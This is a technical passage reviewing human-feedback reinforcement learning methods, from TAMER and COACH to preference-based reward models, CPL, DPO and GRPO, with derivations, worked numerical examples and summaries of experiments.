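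Deep TAMER was compared with algorithms from 2015 and 2016, and later research has largely moved away from its interpretation of feedback. According to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), Deep COACH treats live ratings as advantages, while GUIDE uses them directly as a frequent reward and performs well on difficult visual tasks by doing so. GUIDE also learns to predict the ratings, so training can continue after the person leaves. *Pref-GUIDE* converts ratings given close together in time into preferences between pairs, because a trainer's criteria shift over a session. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) presents TAMER as an early example of evaluative feedback and finds that treating feedback as an advantage is closer to how people behave.

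### When the trainer cannot see ahead

TAMER depends on the trainer's foresight. A beginner at checkers who praises every capture will train an agent that takes pieces even when doing so leads into a trap. Losing won't correct the agent, because the game's result never enters the error it learns from. An agent that used TD learning to learn from results could eventually discover that those captures were mistakes. Knox and Stone expected the agent's performance to depend on what the trainer knew, and thought that TAMER might need changes for tasks with delayed results. They also planned to combine ratings with the task's reward, relying on ratings early and on reward for fine-tuning.

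Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, introduced a version that lets the agent do some of the looking ahead. VI-TAMER learns to predict ratings as before, but it treats each prediction as a reward and plans with it. While the trainer watches, the program repeatedly updates the value of every state:

V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s,a) + γV(s′)]

where the maximum runs over the available actions and s′ is the state that each one leads to. The agent then takes the action with the largest total in the brackets. This brings back bootstrapping, with the predicted rating in the place of the environment's reward.

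A trainer who can't judge the early moves but recognises success can now wait and praise the agent when it reaches the goal, whereas the original TAMER would learn nothing about the early moves from that praise. The agent can also reach the goal from places where nobody has trained it. In the maze, 18 of 19 successfully trained agents with γ = 0.99 reached the goal from every test square off the usual route, though some may have visited those squares during training.

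If the trainer was already thinking ahead, however, VI-TAMER counts the future twice. Suppose an agent is one step from the goal, where the episode ends. The trainer rates finishing at 1 and a detour that delays the finish by one step at 0.9, because the detour still leads to the goal. TAMER chooses to finish, but VI-TAMER takes the detour because it values it at 0.9 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.89, compared with 1 for finishing immediately.

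Knox and Stone found something similar with real ratings. They took the 19 rating models from the Mountain Car experiment and trained new agents for 4,000 episodes to maximise the predicted ratings under different discount factors. With γ = 1, none of the 19 agents reached the goal in the last 500 episodes, and with γ = 0.99, only one did. Yet all 19 collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Agents had learned the task well when they treated each rating as a verdict on a single action, but they learned the wrong behaviour when they added the ratings up.

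This supports the idea behind TAMER, but the trainers had given those ratings to TAMER agents. Knox and Stone strongly suspect that people adjust to the algorithm they are training. If so, the trainers may have judged each action separately because they saw that the agent responded to feedback given that way. When Knox and Stone removed the end of the episode, by sending the car back to the start each time it reached the goal, average performance was best at γ = 0.7. It was only 8.4 steps per episode better than at γ = 0, and the difference was not statistically significant.

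VI-TAMER is the algorithm that the far-sighted maze agents used, so it has the same trouble with large tasks. It also needs a model of where each action leads. Knox and Stone explain that starting with high values would not reliably make it explore, because the predicted ratings change throughout training. High values set only once no longer encourage exploration after the ratings have changed, and resetting them after every change erases what the program has learned.

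Planning ahead doesn't help if the meaning of the ratings changes during training. Knox and colleagues suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so TAMER gives more weight to recent ratings. But this only updates the predictions for actions that the agent still takes and for similar ones. Suppose the agent predicts 1 for a good action and 0.5 for a mediocre one, both based on early praise. The trainer comes to expect the good action and starts rating it 0.2. The prediction for the good action gradually falls below 0.5, and the agent switches to the mediocre one, even though the trainer still considers the good action better. MacGlashan and colleagues later reported that a robot trained with TAMER unlearned behaviour that its trainer had taught it.

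## Feedback as the advantage: COACH puts the person's signal where the TD error stood

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH for trainers whose standards rise as the agent improves. In an online experiment with a virtual dog, they had found that people's ratings of the same step depended on the dog's earlier behaviour. They concluded that people judge an action relative to the agent's current behaviour. The advantage measures an action in the same way, so COACH uses the person's rating in place of the TD error.

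### Where the rating enters the policy gradient

COACH starts from the policy gradient theorem of Sutton and co-workers. The theorem gives the direction in which to change a policy's parameters θ so that the expected return J rises:

∇J = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a)

The first sum runs over states and the second over actions. π(s,a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇π(s,a) is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. The weight d(s) is how often the agent visits s, with later visits discounted.

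An agent can only take one action at a time, so it follows this formula by sampling. After taking action a in state s and receiving a signal f, it updates

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s,a)/π(s,a)

Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for the agent's habits. Without the division, an action that the agent takes nine times as often as another would also get nine times as many updates. Averaged over the actions the agent might take, the update is proportional to

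Σ π(s,a) f ∇π(s,a)/π(s,a) = Σ ∇π(s,a) f

This matches the inner sum of the theorem if f equals Q(s,a) on average.

The signal may also differ from Q(s,a) by an amount v(s) that is the same for every action in the state. Subtracting v(s) changes the average update by v(s) Σ ∇π(s,a), which is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. Any signal with an average of Q(s,a) − v(s) therefore gives a valid update. If v(s) is V(s), the signal is the advantage, which an actor-critic gets from the TD error and COACH gets from the trainer. Bahrpeyma accordingly classes COACH as guidance that acts on the gradient.

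A single update shows the effect. Suppose the policy stores a preference for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities as the simple actor-critic does, a method called softmax. Then ∇π/π is 1 − π for the preference of the chosen action and −π for each of the others. With three equally likely actions, these numbers are 2/3 and −1/3. If all the preferences start at 0, a rating of +1 with a step size of 0.5 raises the chosen one to 0.33 and lowers the other two to −0.17. The chosen action's new probability is

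e^0.33 / (e^0.33 + 2e^−0.17) ≈ 0.45

compared with 0.33 before. A rating of −1 would have lowered it to 0.23 and raised each of the others to 0.38, so the agent would try the alternatives more often without knowing which of them is better.

An agent responds much less to feedback on an action it almost always takes. If it takes the action 99% of the time and the trainer rates that action −1, the preference falls by only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the probability is still 99% after rounding.

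### What the proof asks of the trainer

If the ratings meet this condition, MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Some of the trainer's faults do no lasting harm. Random mistakes average out, and so does uniform generosity, because a trainer who adds 0.5 to every rating only changes v(s). When ratings serve as reward, the same generosity can make an agent pace up and down forever. In COACH it only makes learning noisier, because a poor action may earn praise and become more likely for a while.

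A harder requirement is that Q must describe the agent's current policy. Suppose a robot can cross a narrow bridge or take a detour worth 3. Crossing is worth 10 to a skilled robot, but this one usually falls off, so under its current policy stepping onto the bridge is worth −5. The update that improves that policy favours the detour. A trainer thinking of the finished behaviour will praise the step onto the bridge, and the proof doesn't cover that feedback, even though it may be good teaching. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that giving exact advantages would require the trainer to "peer inside" the agent and see its policy. In practice the trainer has to estimate the policy from what the agent does.

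The sizes of the ratings matter too. Suppose a shortcut saves a robot one second nine times out of ten and delays it by 20 seconds the tenth time. On average, the shortcut is 1.1 seconds slower than the usual route. A trainer who presses +1 each time it works and −1 each time it fails gives an average rating of +0.8, so the agent learns to take the shortcut. TAMER would make the same mistake with these ratings, but COACH's guarantee depends on a scale that lets the trainer show how much better or worse an action was, and many interfaces have only two buttons.

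### Praise that turns into criticism

The advantage of an action can change sign while the action's value stays the same. Suppose a state has three actions worth 2, 6 and 10, and these values don't depend on how the agent acts in that state. If the agent mostly takes the worst action, the state's value V is below 6, so the middle action has a positive advantage. Once the agent mostly takes the best action, V is above 6 and the middle action's advantage is negative.

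| Probabilities of the actions worth 2, 6 and 10 | V | Advantage of the action worth 2 | Advantage of the action worth 6 | Advantage of the action worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.2 | −1.2 | +2.8 | +6.8 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 8.8 | −6.8 | −2.8 | +1.2 |

MacGlashan and colleagues connect these numbers with methods animal trainers use. A trainer praises a rough attempt at first and punishes it later, once the animal can do better. Praise for the right action fades as the action becomes a habit, here from +6.8 to +1.2 and eventually to 0. The trainer also reacts more strongly to large improvements than to small ones, so the learner can tell what is urgent. TAMER can use this last method to some extent, since its ratings are numbers, but it cannot represent the first two. It would average the early praise and later criticism of the middle action into a single prediction.

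This also changes how a person can steer exploration. With TAMER, praise for an adequate action can end the search for a better one. A COACH trainer can praise the adequate action at first, to move the agent in the right direction, and withdraw the praise later. MacGlashan and colleagues think this is especially useful when there are too many possible policies to search. The strategy still depends on the trainer knowing that a better action exists. If the trainer keeps praising the adequate action, its probability keeps rising and the agent tries the alternatives less and less often.

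### Real-time COACH

The basic update assumes that each rating arrives directly after the decision it refers to. Real-time COACH adapts the update to robots that make many decisions a second. At each step it adds the latest creditable decision to an eligibility trace e, and then applies whatever rating has arrived to the whole trace:

e ← λe + ∇π/π for the decision made d steps ago

θ ← θ + α f e

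The fixed delay d allows for the trainer's reaction time, and λ sets how quickly the trace fades. Because a trainer may want to comment on a single movement or on a long stretch of behaviour, the program keeps several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer's button can determine which one it uses. The program also adds up ratings given in quick succession, so three presses of +1 count as 3. If the trainer gives no feedback, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change, so a satisfied trainer can stop without punishing the agent.

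The same kind of trace appears in research on ordinary rewards. *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) describes GPOMDP, an algorithm that keeps a decaying sum of ∇π/π. A trace that decays slowly gives estimates with less bias, because it can credit a reward to the early action that led to it, but more variance, because it also credits many unrelated actions.

If the ratings are true advantages, a long trace has no such benefit. The advantage in any state averages to zero over the agent's own choices, so later ratings add only noise to the updates for earlier decisions. A long trace helps when a rating is a late reward for an earlier action, so a trainer who relies on a long trace is using the rating as a reward, at least for that moment.

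### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose between driving forward, driving backward, turning either way and doing nothing. A program reduced the camera image to features showing roughly where a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top were. The trainer, one of the co-authors, couldn't see these features and gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 using buttons on a game controller. The delay d was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds.

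The trainer taught five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time spent checking that it worked. Three were direct responses to the ball:

- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near;
- turning away from the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near;
- following the ball.

The other two combined simpler skills. To make the robot go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach each object separately and turn away once it got close. With both objects in view, the robot then alternated between them. To teach it to drive to the cylinder, the trainer lured it there with the ball and pressed +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

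TAMER used the same features and learned only the three direct responses. It often forgot earlier lessons when it learned new ones, so the trainer had to repeat the earlier ones. In the alternating task, it lost part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and the robot drifted off course. The lure failed because TAMER credited each rating only to decisions made 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier.

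MacGlashan and colleagues then constructed a case in which praise reliably made TAMER drop the praised action. The robot was supposed to stay still when it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first rewarded staying still near the ball with many quick presses, which added up to a large rating, and then taught the robot to drive forward for the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward. TAMER had predicted a much larger rating for staying still, so the single press lowered that prediction below the one for driving. In COACH, any positive rating makes the action more likely.

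This case shows a difference between the update rules, but the rest of the study is weaker evidence that ratings are advantages. The trainer knew how COACH worked and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, which violates TAMER's assumption that ratings keep their meaning. A trainer who gave the same rating for the same action throughout might have had less trouble with TAMER. The study was also qualitative, with a single trainer and no count of failed attempts.

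The lure result doesn't depend on interpreting feedback as an advantage. The +4 button used a trace with λ = 0.9999, which takes almost four minutes to fade by half at this decision rate. The published algorithm never clears its traces, so after two minutes of training the first decision still has about 70% of its original weight. The trainer was therefore rewarding a long history of decisions for its result, as a delayed reward does.

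The robot also used a variant of the update that adds the rating directly to the chosen action's preference, because this teaches associations faster. With a step size of 0.5, praise for an action that the robot takes 90% of the time raises its probability to about 94%, compared with 91% under the original rule. If the ratings are exact advantages, both rules make the same change on average. But unlike the original rule, the variant doesn't protect against an overly generous trainer. If the trainer gives +1 to everything, the most frequent action receives the most praise and becomes even more frequent.

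### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot relied on the researchers' hand-built image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee et al., 2019) extended COACH to a neural network that learns from raw images in Minecraft. Neural networks usually need far more examples than one person can give, so most of the paper's changes to COACH help the network learn more from each rating.

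The first change is to reuse ratings. The program stores each rating with a window of up to ten decisions that led to it. At every step it draws 16 stored windows at random, computes a trace for each and applies the average. The policy has usually changed since a window was recorded, so the program multiplies each decision's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability when it was taken. An action whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 therefore counts half as much.

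As in Deep TAMER, part of the network learns to compress images before a person starts training the agent. Arumugam and colleagues trained this part on 10,000 images from a randomly acting agent and then froze it, so they only had to use the ratings to train a few small layers on top.

The last two changes make the agent respond visibly to its trainer. The agent always takes the action with the highest probability, because people find it hard to judge behaviour that switches at random. The update also includes a strong entropy bonus, which pushes the action probabilities towards equality. If three actions have probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, one negative rating can change what the agent does.

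These choices break COACH's derivation. The argument that v(s) cancels requires the agent to sample its actions from the policy. An agent that always takes its top action gets ratings only for that action, so a generous trainer strengthens whatever it is already doing, and only criticism makes it try something else. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge this requirement but consider random sampling too burdensome for the trainer. They also limited ratings to −1, 0 and +1, which they describe as a guide to the direction of the update.

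Two of the authors trained the agents, with the game slowed down to give the trainers time to react. In one task the agent had to find a gold block in the middle of a room, and in the other it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge. The second task shows why a person's feedback can be easier to supply than a reward function, since an agent rewarded at each corner would stay at one corner and keep collecting the reward.

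Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 ratings. Deep TAMER also learned to find the block, but needed many ratings before its behaviour changed. On the patrol task it kept stopping, and in some trials it lost what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses, but almost always recovered after a few more updates. The original COACH, with a linear policy on the same compressed images, did not learn either task reliably. It sometimes got stuck repeating one action, however much feedback it received. Arumugam and colleagues suspect the cause was the direct mapping from a large input to a few actions. Another possible cause is the softmax update, because criticism hardly changes a policy that is already almost certain to choose one action.

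The trainers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, which Arumugam and colleagues take as a sign that the feedback depended on the agent's policy. But feedback to Deep TAMER also declined over time in the block task, and a trainer with nothing left to correct would give less feedback however it is interpreted. The comparison between the two algorithms doesn't isolate the effect of treating feedback as an advantage either, because Deep COACH also had an entropy bonus and a different way of assigning credit, the researchers chose the settings by informal tuning, and the trainers knew which algorithm they had designed.

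### Episodic COACH and its theorems

COACH's convergence argument has a gap that doesn't depend on how people give feedback. The weight d(s) in the policy gradient theorem counts later visits for less, but COACH gives a decision at step 10 as much weight as one at step 0. With γ = 0.9, the later decision should have a weight of only 0.35. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, proposed a variant that includes the missing weight:

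e ← e + ∇π/π

θ ← θ + α γᵗ e f

Here t is the number of steps since the episode began. The trace starts at zero in each episode and doesn't decay. The paper calls this algorithm episodic COACH, or E-COACH, and studies it with three kinds of feedback.

With reward feedback, the trainer gives the task's immediate reward for each action. A decision made at step t stays in the trace, so its own rating and all the later ones multiply it. The total is

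γᵗfₜ + γᵗ⁺¹fₜ₊₁ + γᵗ⁺²fₜ₊₂ + … = γᵗ(fₜ + γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …)

where fₜ is the rating for the decision at step t. The bracket is the discounted return from step t. On average this is the update of REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient algorithm that waits for the episode to end and then uses the actual return. From this, Shah and colleagues conclude that E-COACH converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although some changes would still improve the policy. Their proof adds up the updates as though the policy stayed fixed during an episode, while the algorithm changes it at every step, so the result is an approximation that needs small steps. They also mention behavioural evidence that people don't usually give this kind of feedback.

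With policy feedback, the trainer has a target policy in mind and gives 1 for an action that matches it and 0 for any other. Shah and colleagues argue that an agent collects 1 + γ + γ² + … if it always matches the target, and loses a term from this sum with every mismatch, so the policy that collects the most feedback is the target. Another theorem shows that a policy close to the target performs almost as well on the original task. But this theorem assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy, whereas the result for reward feedback guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point.

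This argument relies on a sum over infinitely many steps, so it fails if episodes stop at a goal. In the three-step corridor, the ratings of 1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back are policy feedback, yet an agent earns a higher total by pacing back and forth forever than by walking to the goal. E-COACH adds up future feedback as Q-learning does, so pacing is the better policy by its measure. The theorem still holds for tasks that never end or have a fixed length, and for trainers who keep giving 1 after the agent has reached the goal.

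With advantage feedback, the unfading trace does no harm on average because the later advantages cancel out. Each decision is then credited with only γᵗ times its own advantage, which gives the correct policy gradient. The theorem also covers tasks that end, but it assumes that the trainer gives the exact advantage at every step and adjusts it as the policy changes.

### How much the missing discount matters

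Shah and colleagues illustrate the flaw in the original COACH with five states in a row. The agent starts in the middle. Going left brings rewards of 4 and then 10, while going right brings 10 and then nothing. With a discount factor γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only when γ is above 0.6. COACH ignores γ and values left at 14, so it goes left even at γ = 0.5, where left is worth only 9.

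This example assumes reward feedback and a trace that doesn't fade. With a fading trace, COACH credits the first decision with 4 + 10λ, so setting λ equal to γ makes it choose correctly. Shah and colleagues recognise that λ can discount future rewards in this way. But λ can't supply the outer weight γᵗ, which reduces the influence of decisions made late in an episode.

Standard algorithms leave out the same weight. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, A3C and SAC. All eight omit the weight, and only one of their papers mentions the omission. Nota and Thomas also proved that the update without the weight need not be the gradient of any function, so the usual convergence proofs don't apply.

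Nota and Thomas give an example of the harm that omitting the discount weight can do. A single parameter sets the probability of choosing A over B in every state. An agent that always chooses A receives 1, then −2, then 100, and one that always chooses B receives −1, then 2, then −100. The discount factor is 0, so the algorithm evaluates each decision by its immediate reward. A is better by 2 in the first decision, and B is better by 4 in the second. The correct gradient includes only the first decision, because the weight of the second is zero. Without that weight, the second decision outweighs the first, and the agent learns to choose B every time, which is the worst possible policy whether one counts only the first reward or all of them. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for discount factors of 0.99 and above if the task is long enough.

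Advantage feedback wouldn't prevent this. Subtracting V(s) leaves the average update unchanged, so the original COACH would reach the same policy if a trainer gave exact advantages for this discount factor. Shah and colleagues write that the original algorithm should converge under advantage feedback, citing the argument by MacGlashan and colleagues. But that argument assumes that the agent visits states with the discounted frequencies, an assumption Shah and colleagues had just rejected.

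The example depends on one parameter controlling several states. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the update without the outer weight still reaches the best possible return if the policy is a table with separate entries for each state. The proof assumes exact average updates and some chance of starting in every state. The result makes sense because the missing weight then affects only how fast the agent learns in each state, and improving the policy in one state doesn't make it worse in another. For other policies, the paper shows that the error shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. A neural network shares parameters between states, so Deep COACH has only this weaker guarantee.

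Experiments suggest that the omission often helps. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary PPO with a corrected version on simulated robots. The ordinary version did better in 8 of 12 tasks, even when judged by discounted return. They attribute this mainly to later steps, which help the network learn useful features but hardly count in the corrected version. When they reversed the sign of the rewards late in each episode, making late experience misleading, the corrected version did much better in 10 of 12 tasks.

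A trainer may also not want to maximize the discounted return. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update without the outer weight as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. Someone teaching a robot to follow a ball presumably cares as much about the second minute as about the first, so weighting early decisions more heavily would be a mistake.

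The correction would work poorly in live training. At 30 decisions a second and γ = 0.99, the weight γᵗ falls to 5% after ten seconds and to about one hundred-millionth after a minute. A trainer using E-COACH would have to restart the episode every few seconds, or their ratings would lose almost all effect. The TurtleBot's tasks, such as following a ball, have no natural end at which to restart. The missing weight is a flaw in the proof that COACH converges, but restoring it would make most of the trainer's feedback ineffective on a robot like this one.

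## Comparisons between behaviours: a reward to learn from or an advantage to act on

COACH learns only while a trainer is giving feedback, which rules it out for tasks that take an agent thousands of hours to learn. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) raised this objection in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and used comparisons to avoid the problem. People compare pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of the agent's behaviour. A program fits a reward function to their judgements, and the agent can then practise for as long as it needs with nobody watching. People spent three to five seconds on each pair and between 30 minutes and 5 hours on a whole task.

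### From choices to a reward model

The reward model is a neural network that outputs a number for each state and action. Adding up the numbers over a clip gives the clip's score. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(score 1) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 3 and 2 give 73%, and so do scores of 13 and 12. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

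Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible, by reducing the loss −log P. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks the clip with a score of 3 and 1.31 if they pick the other clip, which leads to a larger correction to the network. Over many comparisons, actions that often appear in preferred clips get higher numbers. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

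The agent and the reward model learn at the same time, so people judge clips of the agent's recent behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that this kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward function is hard to write by hand.

### Human feedback inside the TD error

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues chose two policy gradient methods, A2C and TRPO, to cope with a reward that changes during training. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that early work on language models mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how much one batch of experience can change the policy. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so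 far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The reward model scores only the finished response.

PPO computes the advantage of each token with generalized advantage estimation, which Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, write as a weighted sum of TD errors:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose a response has three tokens and the reward model gives it a reward of 1. The critic values the text before each token at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, and γ is 1. The TD errors are then 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the first token's advantage is 0.2 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.2, the second's is −0.3 + 0.3 = 0, and the third's is 0.6.

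People's judgement enters this calculation only through the reward of 1 in the last TD error. The algorithm therefore keeps the TD error and uses human feedback as an input to it, as the chat-room agent and the arm controller do. Here, though, a model of the person gives the ratings.

### Choosing by regret

This procedure assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example that casts doubt on this. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape reduces the reward, so the first clip has the higher total, but most people would probably prefer the second.

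Knox and colleagues propose that people choose by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] = −Σ A*(s,a)

The stars mark values under an optimal policy. The formula for the probability of a choice stays the same, but a clip's score is its total A* instead of its total reward. The advantage in COACH compares an action with the agent's current policy, whereas A* compares it with the best possible policy. The best action in a state therefore has an A* of 0, and every worse action has a negative A*.

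Knox and colleagues tested the idea with 50 people, who learned a task's rewards as amounts of money and then made 1,812 choices in total between short clips of a delivery van on a grid. On choices held back from fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the person's actual choice, so the improvement is small.

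More direct evidence came from pairs with the same difference in reward, where people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more from start to finish. The regret model also produced near-optimal policies more often than the other model when there were few choices to learn from, although both did well with many. But the study used one small grid world with no randomness, and the participants knew the true rewards. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions, which beginners are less likely to do.

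### Acting on the numbers or adding them up

If people do choose by regret, the usual training procedure produces a network that approximates the optimal advantage function, A*, instead of the reward function its designers intended. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

Suppose each step in the three-step corridor gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the three squares are worth −3, −2 and −1 under the best policy. A step forward always has an A* of 0. A step back from the middle square gives a reward of −1 and leads to a square worth −3, so its action value is −4 and its A* is −4 − (−2) = −2. Stepping back from the last square also has an A* of −2. An agent that knows A* can choose the action with the highest A*, which is always a step forward. It needs no critic or TD error,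 because A* already accounts for future rewards.

An agent can also treat exact A* values as rewards and add them up. Walking straight to the goal then gives a total of 0 and every step back gives −2, so the best policy is unchanged. This holds for any discount factor, because the best possible future total is 0 from every square. Such a reward can speed up learning, since the agent is penalized for a mistake immediately. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, Q-learning learned faster from it than from the task's own reward.

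Comparisons between clips of equal length only determine the differences between the numbers, so adding a constant to every number fits the same choices equally well. A network could, for example, give 1.5 to a step forward and −0.5 to a step back. An agent that picks the higher number still walks to the goal. But an agent that adds the numbers up gains 1 every time it steps forward and back, so it paces forever, which is the positive circuits problem again. If the constant is too low, every circuit loses reward, and an agent that should keep patrolling will try to end the episode.

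Knox and colleagues compared using the learned numbers as a reward with using them as an advantage in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, with simulated trainers who chose by regret. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they had correctly predicted which use would do better, based on whether the most rewarding circuit had a positive or negative total. Making all episodes the same length avoids the problem, because the constant then adds the same amount to every episode. Knox and colleagues also tried extending the clips past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for the added time. This moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

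Knox and colleagues think this explains a puzzle about language model training. Developers have usually trained chatbots as if each response were the last, which amounts to setting γ to 0 between turns. This would be strange if the reward model had learned a reward, because the conversation continues, but it is correct if the model has learned A*. PPO then only helps to find a high-scoring response token by token, and its TD errors involve no prediction of later turns. The explanation depends on people considering the rest of the conversation when they compare responses, and the grid-world experiments can't show whether they do.

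### Learning a policy directly from comparisons

If the learned numbers already show which action to take, the agent may not need a separate reward model. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), introduced by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, trains the policy itself to predict people's choices. It relies on a result for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. For such an agent, the optimal policy and the optimal advantage determine each other:

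A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

Here α is the weight of the bonus. CPL puts the right-hand side into the regret model, so a clip's score becomes α times the discounted sum of the log-probabilities the policy gives the clip's actions.

Suppose α is 1, there is no discounting, and each clip has two actions. The policy gives the actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the other clip 0.5 and 0.8. Raising e to each score gives the products 0.2 and 0.4, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.2/0.6, or one third. Training raises the probabilities of the actions in the preferred clip relative to those in the other. The update uses no reward, critic or TD error. The unknown constant is no longer a problem, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1.

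Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited choices that follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clip's score less weight, which favours actions that appear in the data.

"Contrastive Preference Learning" tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks against P-IQL, which learns a reward model and then trains a policy with a critic. CPL did better on five of the six tasks when the agents received numerical descriptions of the scene. When the agents learned from images and every pair of clips had a label, CPL did better on four tasks and tied on one. With fewer labels, the two methods were about equal on images. CPL took 10.2 hours to train on images and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million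 parameters for P-IQL. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million extra steps of practice.

A program generated the choices in these tests using the regret model, so the tests don't show whether people choose that way. Results with real people's choices were mixed. CPL scored 109 against P-IQL's 89 on one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, but 48 against 72 on one for a walking robot. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking data didn't fit the regret model, because one person had labelled it using rules planned in advance. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL. A designer can also apply the idea to takeovers by treating each one as a preference for the person's action over the agent's.

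Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and co-workers developed for language models, also trains the policy directly. Its starting point is the usual goal of getting a high reward while staying close to a reference model, with a penalty of weight β for moving away. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the policy that best meets this goal:

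π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when a person compares two of them. DPO uses what remains as the response's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, the scores differ by 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, and the formula gives the preferred response a 53% chance of being chosen. For that chance to reach 73%, training would have to raise the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's about 22,000-fold, so a small β lets the policy move a long way from the reference model.

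The DPO score is the reward minus a baseline that depends only on the prompt, so it has the form of an advantage. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which each clip is a single action and both clips start from the same state. They report that it can work as well as reinforcement learning when each response counts as one decision.

### Critics in language-model training

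Many developers who still use reinforcement learning have also dropped the critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, without computing a TD error. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so each token in the successful responses gets +0.5 and each token in the others gets −0.5. GRPO usually then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

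One reason for dropping the critic is to save memory. PPO typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference model (*Learning Without Critics?*, 2025). The critic can also be inaccurate. *GRPO-λ* (2025) notes that developers often start it as a copy of the reward model, which hasn't learned to predict the policy's expected return. According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source community "largely abandoned critics" after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a group average the standard baseline for training language models over several turns.

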